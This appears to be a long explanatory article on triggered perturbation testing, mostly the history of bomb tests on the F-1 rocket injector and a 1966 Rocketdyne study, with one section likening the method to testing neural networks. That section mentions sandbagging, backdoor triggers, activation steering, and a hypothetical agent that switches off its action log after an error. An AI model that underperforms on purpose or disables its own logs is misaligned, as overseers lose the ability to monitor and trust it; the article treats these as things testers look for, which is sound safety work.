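# Triggered perturbation testing: from rocket combustion to neural networks

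## Stability tests, and what can be disturbed in a neural network

Triggered perturbation testing means deliberately disturbing a running system by a controlled amount and measuring whether it returns to normal operation. Rocket engineers adopted it in the 1950s, using devices such as small explosive charges. Researchers now disturb neural networks, the programs behind current artificial intelligence, in a comparable way. They reword a question, alter the numbers inside the network or add random noise to it, and look for behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

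Engineers tested the stability of the F-1, the engine that lifted the Saturn V moon rocket, with an explosive charge. At full power, the engine's chamber burned about two and a half tonnes of propellant a second at some 77 times atmospheric pressure. The engineers mounted a charge of 13.5 grains, less than a gram, in a heat-resistant case on the side of the chamber, and usually set it off within a second of the engine reaching full power. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reports that the first jump in pressure was about as large as the average chamber pressure. The pressure trace then showed swings that either shrank until the pressure was steady again or continued until someone shut off the propellant or the engine broke apart.

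Engineers call this kind of recovery dynamic stability, meaning that the system returns to normal operation within a stated time after a large disturbance. This is a stronger property than ordinary stability, which requires only that the small irregularities of normal operation die away by themselves. The technical word for the disturbance is "perturbation", a controlled change that someone makes to a running system to measure its response.

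An engine that fails to recover has an instability, here a destructive oscillation of the gas in the chamber. A spontaneous instability begins without any deliberate disturbance. A triggered instability starts only when a disturbance exceeds some size; smaller ones die away. Sirignano and Popov point out in *Two-Dimensional Model for Liquid-Rocket Transverse Combustion Instability* that these terms describe how an oscillation begins, not how it behaves once established.

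Spontaneous and triggered instabilities can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Combustion Stability Rating Techniques* (Combs, Hoehn and Webb, 1966), a study by the engine maker Rocketdyne for the US Air Force, notes that disturbances large enough to trigger an instability can arise during normal running, for example from a brief irregularity in the propellant flow. An observer would record the failure as spontaneous, even though a large disturbance triggered it. An engine with a clean record may therefore just not have had a large enough disturbance yet.

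The damp time is the time from the disturbance until the oscillation has died away. Engineers set a limit on it for each mode, which is a natural pattern of oscillation with its own frequency and shape. In Fastrac, an engine that NASA developed for the X-34 research vehicle, the lowest sideways mode of the gas had a frequency of 1,922 cycles a second. Rocker's *Characterization Of Low-Frequency Combustion Stability Of The Fastrac Engine* gives the longest acceptable damp time, in milliseconds, as 1,250 divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz. The limit for this mode was therefore 29 milliseconds, or about 55 cycles. After that, any remaining oscillations had to stay within 10% of the average chamber pressure. Fastrac met both conditions with damping cavities built into the chamber.

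These figures look more exact than the judgement behind them. Casiano, Kenny and Hulka write in *Combustion Stability Evaluation of Artificial Disturbance Dynamic Response* that the general guideline for evaluating such tests is ambiguous. An engineer can follow one mode, that mode together with its nonlinear components, or a wide band of the pressure signal that contains several modes. The choice can affect whether an engine counts as "settled".

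### Why waiting for failures tells little

Combs and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to judge small design changes by firing an engine many times and counting the failures, and simple arithmetic supports them. An engine that goes unstable in one firing out of a hundred has a 37% chance of getting through a hundred firings with no instability. If a modification halved the failure rate from 2% to 1%, engineers would need about 2,300 firings of each version to detect the improvement at the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). The whole development of the F-1 took about 3,200 full-scale tests, by Oefelein and Yang's count.

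Another method that uses no explosives is to change the operating conditions, such as the temperature of the hydrogen entering the chamber, until the engine becomes unstable. Engineers then measure how far those conditions are from normal operation. The advantage of this method is that the engine itself produces the disturbances. But the engine may become unstable only under conditions far from any it will meet in flight, and that instability may have a different cause from one that would occur in flight.

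A deliberate disturbance can test an engine at its normal operating point. The engineer chooses when to trigger it, and so can limit how long the hardware stays in a destructive state. Charges of increasing size give a scale for comparing designs, and the position of the charge influences which mode starts. Combs and colleagues use the term stability rating for measuring how well an engine resists or recovers from instability. Graded disturbances also make the test more like system identification, which builds a model of a system from its measured inputs and outputs.

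All of this rests on the assumption, which Combs and colleagues present as a long-standing belief, that an engine's inherent stability goes together with its ability to absorb large disturbances. They also list three drawbacks. A device inside the chamber disrupts the flow, the device and the combustion both vary from test to test, and no one could be certain that an artificial explosion resembled the jolts that occur naturally. They thought the advantages clearly outweighed these problems. Better equipment can reduce the first two, but the third concerns what the result means, and it applies fully to neural networks.

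### How an oscillation keeps itself going

The energy that can shake an F-1 to pieces comes from the propellant; a gram of explosive does not contain enough. Juniper and Sujith (2018), in *Sensitivity and Nonlinearity of Thermoacoustic Oscillations*, compare the mechanism to a piston engine with a sound wave in place of the piston. The wave squeezes and expands the gas, and it also disturbs the flame. If the disturbed flame gives off extra heat when the local pressure is high, the gas does more work expanding than it took to compress it, and the surplus strengthens the wave, which then disturbs the flame more.

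The flame reacts to the wave after a delay, and a slight change in that delay can determine whether the extra heat arrives at high pressure, which strengthens the oscillation, or at low pressure, which weakens it. A liquid rocket releases up to 50 gigawatts per cubic metre, so even an inefficient process can produce a large oscillation. Juniper and Sujith put the sufficient efficiency at roughly 0.1%. To sustain the oscillation, the burning must add at least as much energy to each passing wave as damping removes.

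A weak pressure wave may not change the burning enough to sustain itself, while a somewhat larger one grows very fast. Juniper (2012), in *Triggering in thermoacoustics*, describes how rocket motors of the 1960s that seemed stable and quiet would jump to sustained oscillation after a big enough impulse. Such a motor can keep running either quietly or with oscillations. The basin of attraction of each way of running is the set of starting states from which the system returns to it. A bomb test checks whether an explosive charge knocks the engine out of the quiet basin.

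Sirignano and Popov also distinguish driven oscillations from self-excited ones, which matters for networks. A driven oscillation lasts only as long as something outside keeps pushing it. The dangerous oscillations in liquid rockets are self-excited, so they continue and grow on the engine's own energy even after the initial disturbance stops.

### Inside a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. It then passes the results to the next layer. During training, a computer makes many small adjustments to the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. In ordinary use, the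 weights then stay fixed, but the numbers that the layers compute, called activations, change with the input.

A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. As the network processes a token, its layers can also use the activations of earlier tokens, so the beginning of a sentence can affect the end. The last layer gives a score s_i to each token i in the vocabulary, and the probability of token i is e^(s_i) divided by the sum of e^(s_j) over all tokens j. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A page of writing takes several hundred passes.

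A tester can disturb this process in three places, and the input is the easiest to reach. Anyone can misspell a word in a question, rephrase the question, or add faint noise to a photograph. A backdoor trigger is also a specific input, and its exact content activates a behaviour hidden in the model, whereas a triggered instability depends on the size of the disturbance.

Only a tester who can run the model from its files can change its activations. The tester picks a layer with activations h and replaces them with h + αv, where v is a list of numbers of the same length and α sets the strength of the change. Researchers call this steering when the tester chooses v to push the model's behaviour in one direction.

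Disturbing the weights requires the same access. The tester adds small random numbers to them, and the change affects every pass until someone restores the original values. The test is more like running an engine with slightly misdrilled injector holes than setting off a bomb, which is over in an instant. One use is detecting sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability on a test.

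In a neural network, a tester can replace the pressure trace with output probabilities, accuracy on a set of tasks, or behavior over a long task, depending on how much they want to know. Output probabilities are the finest measure, since a disturbance may move the probability of "yes" from 0.80 to 0.74 without changing the written answer. Accuracy is coarser but easier to interpret. Behavior over a long task, such as whether a model repairing software deletes files it should have left alone, is closest to what people worry about, but it is noisy and slow to collect. Because software usually picks tokens with some randomness, two undisturbed runs of the same task can differ, so a tester needs many runs with and without the disturbance before attributing any difference to it.

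### A single pass has no feedback loop

Combustion instability needs a loop in time: the wave alters the burning, and the burning alters the wave. A single pass through a language model of the usual design contains no such loop. The numbers go from the first layer to the last and never return. A disturbance at the tenth of forty layers can grow or fade over the remaining thirty, but it goes through each of them once and then the pass is over. Nothing oscillates, so damp time has no meaning here, and the nearest substitute would be the number of layers over which the effect fades. (Recurrent networks, an older design, do feed activations back into earlier steps of the computation, and for them the comparison with the engine is more direct.)

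The top of the network feeds back to the bottom only through the model's output, which software appends to the text to form the next input. Activations from earlier tokens remain available to later ones, but they feed only into higher layers.

Unlike the gas in a rocket chamber, the text fed back into a language model can stay exactly the same after a small disturbance. Suppose the software always picks the most probable token, and a brief disturbance lowers that token's probability from 0.80 to 0.74. The software still picks it, so the same text goes back in and only the stored activations differ. A stronger disturbance can change which token is picked, and every later pass then works on different text. This may not matter if the new word is a synonym, but if it is "not", the rest of the answer may reach the opposite conclusion. Language models sometimes repeat a sentence over and over,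 with each copy making another more probable, which is about the closest text comes to a self-excited oscillation.

An agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, so that it can run commands and use the results to choose its next action. This adds a second loop, because the agent's actions change its surroundings, which then supply its next input. Some of these changes, such as a deleted file, remain even if someone wipes the conversation and starts again.

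The distinction between driven and self-excited oscillations gives a practical check. A tester steers a model until it behaves badly, then removes the steering vector and lets the model continue. If the bad behaviour stops at once, the vector was driving it. If it continues because of what the model has already written or done, the disturbance has triggered behaviour that sustains itself, which is much closer to what happens in a triggered engine.

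### Latent instability

A latent instability of a neural network is a harmful change in behaviour that does not appear in ordinary tests but that a plausible disturbance can trigger. A single wrong answer to a slightly reworded medical question could qualify, so the instability need not involve an oscillation or even a loop. Showing that the behaviour is absent without a disturbance requires many undisturbed runs. If it never appears in 300 such runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it occurs less than about 1% of the time.

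Harm has to mean something more specific than breakdown. Any network produces nonsense under enough noise, just as any engine fails under enough explosive, and a tester can't learn about a model's hidden tendencies from gibberish. A useful control is a random disturbance of the same size. If it produces the same behaviour as the original disturbance, the content of the original did not matter, though the model may still be fragile.

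The plausibility of a disturbance is harder to establish. Typing errors, garbled tool output and small weight changes from software updates all occur in ordinary use, but users don't steer a model by adding a vector to its activations. A finding that depends on steering therefore needs a further argument that some real input could push the activations the same way. Rocket engineers had a similar doubt about artificial explosions.

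Suppose an agent completes a thousand software tasks without switching off the log that records its actions. The tester then repeats the tasks, adding an error message of a kind that the agent's tools actually produce. In forty of the thousand runs, the agent switches off the log and leaves it off after the error has cleared. A harmless message of equal length does not have this effect. This would count as finding a latent instability, provided the fault lay with the agent and not with the test equipment. The Fastrac tests illustrate the risk of confusing the two. Many ordinary firings showed pressure oscillations at around 500 hertz, some of them above the 10% limit. Rocker reports that the engineers traced the oscillations to a noisy constriction in the fuel line that fed the chamber, and eliminated them by widening it. In a test of an agent, a simulated tool that returns impossible results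 could mislead the tester in the same way.

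## The F-1 engine: bomb tests and the redesign of the injector

In its first years, the F-1 became unstable without any explosive charge. Rocketdyne, which built the engine, ran 44 full-scale injector tests between January 1959 and May 1960, using cheap, heavy hardware at about two-thirds of the final thrust. Oefelein and Yang report that 20 of these firings became unstable spontaneously, with pressure swings well above 100% of the average chamber pressure. The flame burned the injector face each time.

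The injector sprays the propellants into the chamber. In the F-1 it is a metal disc about a metre across, with rings of small holes that alternate between kerosene and liquid oxygen. The holes are in groups of two or three, angled so that their jets collide a short way from the face and break up into a fan of droplets. Calculations from the 1960s suggested that the oxygen droplets evaporated within about 8 cm of the face and the kerosene droplets within about 25 cm. Rocketdyne had derived the shape of the chamber and nozzle from earlier engines and was confident in it, so the search for stability focused on the injector.

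Most of the F-1's destructive oscillations were in the first tangential mode, in which the gas sloshes from side to side and the pressure is high at one point of the chamber wall when it is low at the opposite point. In the F-1 this pattern usually spun, at about 500 turns a second. The wall was just over three metres in circumference, so the pressure peak travelled at roughly 1,600 metres a second. The motion did the most harm near the injector, where the gas swept sideways across sprays that had not yet finished mixing.

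A baffle obstructs this motion with metal walls that project from the injector face and divide it into compartments, partly sheltering the sprays as they form. The F-1's standard baffle was 7.62 cm (three inches) high and had 13 compartments.

### Project First

The instability became urgent in 1962. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* describes a combustion disturbance that blew off both fuel lines, after which the oxygen-rich flame burned up the engine. Ten more episodes followed, two of which destroyed the engine. NASA had no other engine that could get astronauts to the Moon. A committee of specialists took up the problem in July 1962, and Rocketdyne began a stability programme called Project First in October. The programme ran until September 1966, when the F-1 qualified for crewed flight, and accounted for about 2,000 of the engine's roughly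 3,200 full-scale tests.

According to Rocketdyne's *History*, a series of quarterly reports on Project First, the company's stability committee started with a list of 18 possible causes of the instability, from weak chamber mounts to the temperature of the chamber wall. In November 1962 it drew up six requirements for a stable injector, such as not leaking and controlling how the burning spreads along the chamber. The members called these requirements "platitudes" because they had no test results or adequate theory to support them.

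The project began with three injectors. Two had the same pattern of holes, called 5U, but only one of them had a baffle. The baffle reduced the pressure swings from about 150% of the average chamber pressure to about 65%, but spontaneous instability became more frequent. The third injector, which had double rows of holes and a baffle, produced swings that reached 400%. In all three, the oscillation continued until someone cut off the propellant. Rocketdyne concentrated on the baffled 5U injector, partly because its failures were less likely to destroy the engine.

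### When the bomb tests began

The primary sources give no starting date for the F-1 bomb tests, though some accounts place them in 1959–61. According to Rocketdyne, tests with 50-grain bombs were already under way at Edwards Air Force Base when the committee formed in October 1962. Rocketdyne also mentions an injector that had run stably but could not damp the oscillations set off by a bomb.

There may have been earlier tests. In the same months, the committee heard a review of twelve older F-1 injectors, which classed five as dynamically stable based on two-second firings. If the reviewers used the term in its usual sense, someone had deliberately disturbed those injectors, but the summary of the review does not mention bombs. Oefelein and Yang describe the instabilities of 1959–60 only as spontaneous. The bomb tests therefore started no later than October 1962, and the systematic campaign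 was part of Project First.

The committee first had to make the tests comparable, because flow rates, mixture and thrust had varied too much between earlier firings. It set limits outside which a test should not go ahead, such as a mixture of 2.35 to 2.5 kilograms of oxygen per kilogram of fuel. It also specified pressure sensors that could follow oscillations of up to 10,000 cycles a second. The sensors were to be placed at different angles around the chamber so that analysts could work out from the timing how a wave moved. Analysts still had to be careful with the readings. When a steady 300-hertz oscillation appeared on one test stand, the committee suspected that it came from the way a sensor was mounted.

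Someone proposed using bombs of graded sizes to build a rating scale. The committee rejected this for the time being because oscillations still took too long to die out. Such a scale can distinguish between designs only if some of them recover from the explosions.

The committee also tried a pulser, a non-explosive device that sent a sudden surge of pressure into the fuel supply. It had worked well on the H-1, a smaller Rocketdyne engine. On the F-1 it produced a pulse of about 12,000 pounds per square inch in the fuel, but the chamber pressure changed by only about 50 pounds per square inch, less than 5% of its normal value. Four firings with the pulser produced no instability, even though the injector had the same unit number, 067, as the double-row injector whose spontaneous oscillations reached 400%. The negative result was almost worthless as evidence of stability, because the pulse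 was so weak where the propellants burned. A tester who disturbs any system needs to measure the disturbance where it is supposed to act and, ideally, try it first on a specimen known to fail.

### The bomb test in its final form

In the final version of the test, the 13.5-grain charge on the side of the chamber went off within about a second of full thrust and roughly doubled the local pressure. Its 15-cm-long case was made of ablative material, which wore away slowly, carrying off heat.

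The damp-time limit for the qualification engine was 45 milliseconds, or about 22 cycles at 500 hertz. The formula later applied to the Fastrac engine would have allowed 56 milliseconds at the same frequency.

Rocketdyne's *History* for the last three months of 1964 reports that the engine damped three bombs within the 100 milliseconds then allowed, as part of the demonstration for its flight rating. Within about a year the limit was less than half that. But the charge had shrunk from 50 grains to 13.5, so a pass in 1965 and a failure in 1962 were not results of quite the same test.

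Popular accounts disagree about where the bomb sat. SpaceWar describes a small bomb in the centre of the engine, ignited at the same time as the engine. An online article, *Rocketdyne F 1*, describes charges that exploded outside the chamber and acted through a tube set at a tangent to it. Oefelein and Yang, who worked from the test logs, describe the charge as side-mounted. The accounts may refer to different stages of the programme. The position matters because the first tangential mode in a simple round chamber has no pressure swing at the centre and its largest swing at the wall, so a charge at the wall is much better placed to start it.

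Rocketdyne also had to test the bombs themselves. In late 1964 it had two failures with experimental bombs designed to throw less shrapnel. The engineers found that the bombs' plastic-shelled blasting cap could fail to detonate when triggered by heat, and stopped using it. They also photographed exploding bombs at up to 440,000 frames a second. They could then use the speed of the shock wave to look up its pressure in blast tables, and so measure the disturbance independently of the engine. One of these bombs had a thinned wall to imitate the erosion that would occur in the chamber.

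### Getting the engine to recover

Oefelein and Yang give the damp times after each main change to the baffled 5U injector. Unit numbers identify individual pieces of hardware, and all results are for 13.5-grain bombs.

| Injector and change | Damp time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Unit 076 as first built | did not recover |
| Unit 076, fuel holes enlarged from 4.04 to 7.14 mm | 420 ± 368 |
| Unit 076, fuel holes enlarged again to 8.89 mm | 200 ± 150 |
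| Unit X007, fuel holes enlarged from 4.22 to 5.79 mm | average 183, range 10 to 530 |
| Unit 083, fuel jets colliding farther from the face | average 27, range 7 to 50 |
| Units 092 and 056, before canting the oxygen sprays beside the baffle | about 60 |
| Units 092 and 056, after canting them | under 13 |

Enlarging the fuel holes moved the burning away from the injector. The same amount of fuel passed through wider holes, so the jets slowed from 46 metres a second to 16 and then 11, and they broke into larger droplets that took longer to evaporate. Near the injector face, oxygen vapour was spread unevenly around the chamber, so sideways movement of the gas could carry fuel into regions with more or less oxygen and change the burning rate in time with the wave. The oxygen was more evenly spread farther downstream, so the same movement affected the burning rate less.

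These early improvements were erratic. For unit 076 with 7.14 mm holes, the scatter was nearly as large as the average. Unit X007 could settle in 10 milliseconds after one bomb and take more than half a second after another, even with the same design and charge size. Under the later 45-millisecond limit, it could have passed comfortably or failed by a factor of more than ten, so the engineers would have learned very little from one good result.

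In unit 083 the engineers reduced the angle of each fuel jet from 20 to 15 degrees, so that the fuel jets collided farther from the face than the oxygen jets did. The average damp time fell from 183 to 27 milliseconds, but a small part of that fall came from the fuel flowing more slowly in unit 083 than in X007. A second series of tests, at a fuel speed of about 46 metres a second, gives a cleaner comparison. No earlier injector had shown any tendency to recover at that speed, but unit 083 recovered in 149 milliseconds on average, although it took 414 milliseconds after one bomb.

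The speed and angle of the oxygen jets also affected how quickly disturbances died away. When the engineers raised the jets' speed to 68.5 metres a second in a related injector, unit 082, it damped the disturbances from six bombs in 14 milliseconds or less. But this speed required more than twice the usual pressure drop, and the engine's performance suffered. The engineers got a similar benefit at a lower speed by making the oxygen jets collide at a steeper angle, which gave the spray more sideways motion. The disturbances from twelve bombs then died away in 9 milliseconds on average.

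Oefelein and Yang give the most credit to a small change. The engineers tilted, or canted, the oxygen sprays next to the baffle walls so that less propellant burned right beside the metal. In four series of tests, this cut damp times from about 60 milliseconds to less than 13.

The complete flight-rating injector included this change, but its listed average damp time is 46 milliseconds, from seven tests. Oefelein and Yang do not reconcile the two figures. They may differ partly because the engineers did not always count the same kinds of oscillation when they measured damp time.

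None of these changes worked without a baffle. The engineers tried wider fuel holes, the shallower fuel angle and a wider gap at the chamber wall on flat-faced injectors, and none of the injectors recovered from a bomb. It was less clear how the baffle helped. Versions with 4, 9, 21 and 53 compartments showed no consistent connection between the number of compartments and the damping. Most of the burning happened beyond the ends of the baffle walls, which led to the conjecture that the baffle protected small regions of slow-moving flame that kept the rest of the propellant alight.

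### Resurging

The larger fuel holes had caused a new problem, which the engineers called resurging. After a bomb went off, the 500-hertz oscillation would begin to die away, and then a sudden jump in pressure would start it again. These surges came somewhat irregularly, typically 100 to 160 times a second, and sometimes stopped by themselves. They appeared in every bomb test of an injector with enlarged fuel holes. They probably explain much of the scatter in the damp times, since an engine might damp each wave quickly and still take half a second to become quiet.

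The engineers therefore had to decide what to count as recovery. The injector for the preliminary flight rating, the first of the engine's three official milestones, is listed with an average damp time of 108 milliseconds. In a later series that ignored resurging, the same unmodified unit averaged 16 milliseconds. From the second figure alone, the injector would appear to have easily met the eventual limit.

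The committee had noticed the surges in pressure traces in late 1962. Rocketdyne attributed them at the time to "globs" of unburned propellant that exploded in odd places downstream of the injector. Two years later its engineers pursued a different explanation, an oscillation in the liquid-oxygen supply. They had seen one at 120 to 140 hertz during normal operation, and their mathematical model of the supply system was marginally unstable at 150 hertz. According to the model, a pressure drop of 380 pounds per square inch across the oxygen side of the injector would cure the problem. Rocketdyne modified an injector and reached 350, but the resurging persisted. This is evidence against the model but doesn't refute it, because the modification fell short of the target.

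The more successful explanation was close to the original guess. A thin film of fuel flowed down the chamber wall to cool it. Oefelein and Yang describe how the pressure wave from a bomb could tear pockets of fuel off this film and throw them into the flame, where they burned suddenly and produced another wave. Reducing the film from 10.9% to 4.6% of the fuel made resurging much less frequent and improved performance, because more of the fuel burned properly.

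The film was an ordinary part of the engine and did no harm in normal running. It mattered only because a large disturbance could break it up. A linear test with small signals would probably have missed this threshold effect.

### Three hours without an instability

The injector for the preliminary flight rating ran for a total of 11,040 seconds, just over three hours, without a spontaneous instability, but it did not recover consistently from a 13.5-grain bomb.

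The clean record came largely from a separate set of changes. On 17 December 1962 an engine exploded on the test stand, and the engineers at first suspected combustion instability. High-speed film and pressure records led Rocketdyne to conclude instead that flame had spread backwards behind the injector face before the explosion. The engineers responded by adding dams, inserts and flame arresters inside the injector, which they called the "Kitchen Sink" devices. According to Oefelein and Yang, devices of this kind greatly reduced spontaneous instability, especially in injectors without a baffle, but none of them made an injector more likely to recover from a bomb.

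Preventing an oscillation was therefore a separate problem from stopping one that had started, at least in this engine. The flow devices made the natural disturbances smaller or rarer, while the changes to the holes and sprays altered what happened after a disturbance. Engineers could tell whether those changes had worked only by creating a disturbance deliberately.

The clean record did not rule out a substantial risk of failure. A full-length firing lasted about 150 seconds, so 11,040 seconds is equivalent to about 74 of them. If every firing carried the same risk, 74 successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 4% per firing, or nearly one launch in five for a rocket with five engines. This estimate is rough. Many of the tests were shorter than a full firing, and the risk may have been concentrated at start-up, so the true uncertainty could be larger or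 smaller.

The failed bomb tests showed that the engine could sustain an oscillation under normal operating conditions, but not that anything in a real flight would disturb it enough to start one.

### A buzz that needed no bomb

Unit 082, one of the fastest-damping injectors, introduced another oscillation, which the engineers called "buzz". This low, regular pressure wave of about 500 hertz appeared during ordinary running when they made the injector's oxygen jets collide at a steeper angle. Buzz usually began spontaneously, rarely grew and seldom did damage. It became the main remaining oscillation as resurging became less common in later injectors.

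The bomb test measured how quickly a large oscillation died out. It was not designed to detect buzz, a small oscillation that the engine produced continuously, so an injector could pass the test easily and still buzz. The engineers detected buzz in the pressure traces of normal firings, which they had to examine anyway.

The engineers never fully understood buzz. Its pattern matched the first tangential mode, but longer baffles, which should have weakened that mode, had little effect. Buzz became more common as the angle between the oxygen jets increased, and less common when the engineers canted the sprays away from the baffle. So not all the changes that shortened damp times made buzz worse.

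Rocketdyne filmed colliding jets of water and saw waves spreading through the spray from the point of collision. The waves were much stronger at the steep angle used in unit 082 than at the shallower angle used in the flight-rating injector. Such waves could make the amount of burning rise and fall, but tests with cold water are weak evidence of what happens in a flame. The engineers also fitted the flight-rating injector with 270 dividers in the oxygen passages and 40 small dams in the baffle. According to Oefelein and Yang, the later work on buzz was only moderately successful.

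Buzz also provides some of the best evidence that the bomb test measured something relevant to flight. It arose in the engine itself, and in engines with poor damping it could set off the steep, violent waves that did the damage. Engines with better damping were safer against it. This supports the engineers' assumption that an engine that absorbs artificial shocks well will also tend to absorb natural ones, although buzz is only one kind of natural disturbance.

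### The cost in performance

In November 1962 Richard Priem, a combustion specialist at NASA's Lewis Research Center, told the Rocketdyne committee that "stability and performance are incompatible." Much of what followed supported his view. Engineers measure a rocket engine's performance by its specific impulse, the thrust it produces for each unit of propellant weight burned per second. It is given in seconds, and higher is better. The 5U injector without a baffle reached 261 seconds, one more than the requirement. Rocketdyne still chose the baffled version, which reached only 252 seconds because some of the fuel went to cooling the baffle.

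Some remedies damped the waves quickly but reduced performance too much. The engineers fitted one baffled injector with a ring that filled the corner between the injector and the chamber wall, where waves tended to grow. In 25 tests, the disturbance from every bomb died away in less than 20 milliseconds, but specific impulse fell to 239 seconds. Removing the outermost rings of holes, to leave a wider gap at the wall, cut the average damp time from 165 to 7 milliseconds in a few tests. This change also reduced performance significantly, and the engineers left it out of the flight-rating design.

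Oefelein and Yang cite unit X033 as further evidence of a trade-off. This injector distributed the propellants more evenly and burned them more efficiently than the flight-rating design, but in its third test the oscillation from a bomb lasted until the chamber pressure fell at shutdown. But Rocketdyne noted in late 1964 that the sprays beside X033's baffle were not canted. The injector therefore lacked the feature that had shortened damp times the most, and its failure may have had little to do with its efficiency.

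The final engine was more stable and performed better than the early baffled designs. The engineers had completed the stability demonstrations for flight qualification by November 1965, and spent much of the remaining time on performance. The qualified design averaged a specific impulse of 265.4 seconds across 703 engine tests. Reducing the cooling film had helped both stability and performance, and later changes improved the flow of propellant to the injector. Many individual changes improved either stability or performance and worsened the other, but this trade-off did not set a fixed limit for the engine as a whole.

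The engineers also bombed the qualified injector at chamber pressures and mixtures of fuel and oxygen other than those it was designed for. It recovered fastest at the design pressure and mixture. The damp time measured there was therefore close to the best the engine could do, and an engine running under other conditions had less margin than in the qualification tests.

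## The 1966 Rocketdyne study of the test method itself

The F-1's bomb tests did not show how much of the scatter in damp times came from the engine and how much from the bombs. In September 1966 Combs and colleagues at Rocketdyne reported on a programme that tested the disturbances themselves. They wanted to know whether engineers could convert a rating obtained with one device into a rating obtained with another. Only a few earlier studies had tried several devices on the same engine, and those studies were incomplete.

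The programme compared three devices. A bomb sits inside the chamber and sends a blast in all directions. A pulse gun fires a powder cartridge through a short barrel in the chamber wall, and a metal diaphragm holds the gas back until the pressure breaks it. The third device blows nitrogen or helium in from the side and steadily increases the flow. If the combustion becomes unstable, the flow at that moment is the engine's rating, so a single firing can be enough to rate the engine.

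### Measuring the disturbance outside the engine

The engineers first exploded bombs in the open air, beside pressure sensors and a camera that took about 73,000 pictures a second. The speed c of the blast wave at the surface of the bomb's case followed a simple rule:

c ∝ W^0.186 / T^0.557

Here W is the weight of explosive and T is the thickness of the case. Doubling the explosive raised the speed by about 14%, while doubling the case thickness lowered it by about 32%. By this rule, a 13.5-grain charge in a case 0.17 inches thick produced an initial pressure of 199 pounds per square inch (psi). The same charge in a half-inch case produced 58 psi, half as much as a 3.2-grain charge did in the thin case.

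Charge weight is therefore a poor measure of the size of a disturbance. This makes F-1 results from different years harder to compare, because the bombs' cases changed as well as their charges.

Pulse guns were less regular. Each shot produced two pressure fronts, one when the diaphragm broke and a second from powder that was still burning. The second front travelled faster and tended to catch up with the first. Results varied considerably between shots with the same charge, so the engineers used averages.

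### The chamber and the firings

Combs and colleagues fired a chamber with a nominal thrust of 10,000 pounds, less than a hundredth of the F-1's. It was 29 cm across and ran at 150 psi, about ten times atmospheric pressure. The oxidizer was nitrogen tetroxide, and the fuel was usually an equal mixture of hydrazine and a related compound, UDMH, though some firings used UDMH alone. The nominal mixture was 1.6 parts oxidizer to one part fuel by mass.

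The engineers tried two injectors behind a three-bladed baffle that divided the space at the injector. In the triplet injector, two jets of fuel struck one jet of oxidizer. The doublet injector used pairs of jets, with the same propellant in some pairs and different propellants in others. Its flame spread farther down the chamber than the triplet injector's.

Each firing lasted about two and a half seconds. The engineers could schedule up to four disturbances per firing, 400 milliseconds apart. They set an automatic monitor to stop the engine if oscillations stayed above 50 psi for 100 milliseconds. In 86 firings they introduced 148 disturbances: 56 bombs, 81 pulse-gun charges and 11 gas flows.

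The researchers had chosen this engine because it had shown dynamic stability in an earlier programme. They expected it to recover from nearly every bomb, which would let them relate damp time to charge size. But the triplet injector, which had previously seemed insensitive to bombs, recovered from only 4 of 18.

Since the earlier tests, a metal chamber had replaced one with an ablative wall, and an uncooled copper baffle had replaced an aluminium one that sprayed fuel from its edges. The study doesn't establish that these changes caused the difference. Even so, the earlier rating was a poor predictor for an engine that looked much the same.

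### What the engineers could predict

The size of the first pressure wave was the most predictable part of the response. For bombs with the triplet injector, the engineers fitted this equation:

P / (1 + cos α) = 46.3 + 7.63W − 10.4ℓ

P is the pressure of the first wave in psi, W the charge in grains, and ℓ the bomb's distance from the injector in inches. The angle α corrects for the direction from which the wave hits the sensor, since a head-on wave gives a higher reading than a grazing one. Each extra grain raised the corrected pressure by about 7.6 psi, and each inch downstream reduced it by about 10.4 psi. The typical error was 14 psi. Case thickness does not appear because all the bombs in this series had the same case.

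The engineers then tested their equations for the doublet injector on new combinations of charge, case and position. For three of the bombs, the predictions were off by 10 to 13% on average. The error was 28% for a bomb at the centre of the chamber, and 20% and 45% for two pulse-gun shots. This is a better check than the quality of the original fit, because the engineers made the predictions before the firings.

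The equations worked only within limits. Charges of 25 grains produced waves about as large as those from 13.5 grains. In two firings with bombs at the same position, the four sensors measured between 238 and 280 psi for the larger charge and between 234 and 263 psi for the smaller. Only two of the 25-grain bombs went off as planned, and Combs and colleagues could not explain why the waves stopped growing. If this limit is real, a tester who keeps adding explosive may wrongly believe that the test is getting harsher.

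The bomb's position had a more surprising effect. Bombs in the narrowing part of the nozzle, 10.2 inches from the injector, produced first waves about five times as large as the equation predicted. The wave may have grown as it travelled through more of the burning spray, or a reflection from the nozzle may have reinforced it.

The pulse guns also had a lower threshold. Waves that started below about 40 psi near the point of entry died out, while stronger waves usually grew as they crossed the chamber. The engineers found no such threshold for bombs. One 5.5-grain bomb near the wall produced readings of only 38 psi at one sensor and 70 psi at another, and the instability that followed lasted until the monitor stopped the engine. Another bomb of the same weight, at the centre of the chamber, produced about 42 psi and no lasting oscillation.

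The type of oscillation a device started was partly predictable. Bombs at the centre started the first radial mode, in which the pressure rises at the centre as it falls at the wall. Pulse guns that fired along the wall mostly started a spinning first tangential mode, the same sideways motion that damaged the F-1. The smallest bombs away from the centre sometimes started the first tangential mode too, and others started the second tangential mode. Combs and colleagues could describe these tendencies but not express them as an equation.

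### Why recovery looked random

The engineers could not predict from any of this whether the chamber would recover. With the triplet injector, for nearly every bomb that the chamber recovered from, both a larger and a smaller one had caused a lasting instability. The same was true of the bomb's position and the strength of the first wave. With the doublet injector, seven bombs went off halfway between the centre and the wall. Only one caused an oscillation that did not die away, and that bomb had produced the weakest first wave.

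Two of the pulse-gun firings show the problem most clearly. Both used the same injector, charge, diaphragm and position, under almost the same operating conditions. The two pressure traces were nearly identical for about 4 milliseconds. Then the oscillation faded in one firing but kept growing in the other, becoming a sustained instability about 3 milliseconds later.

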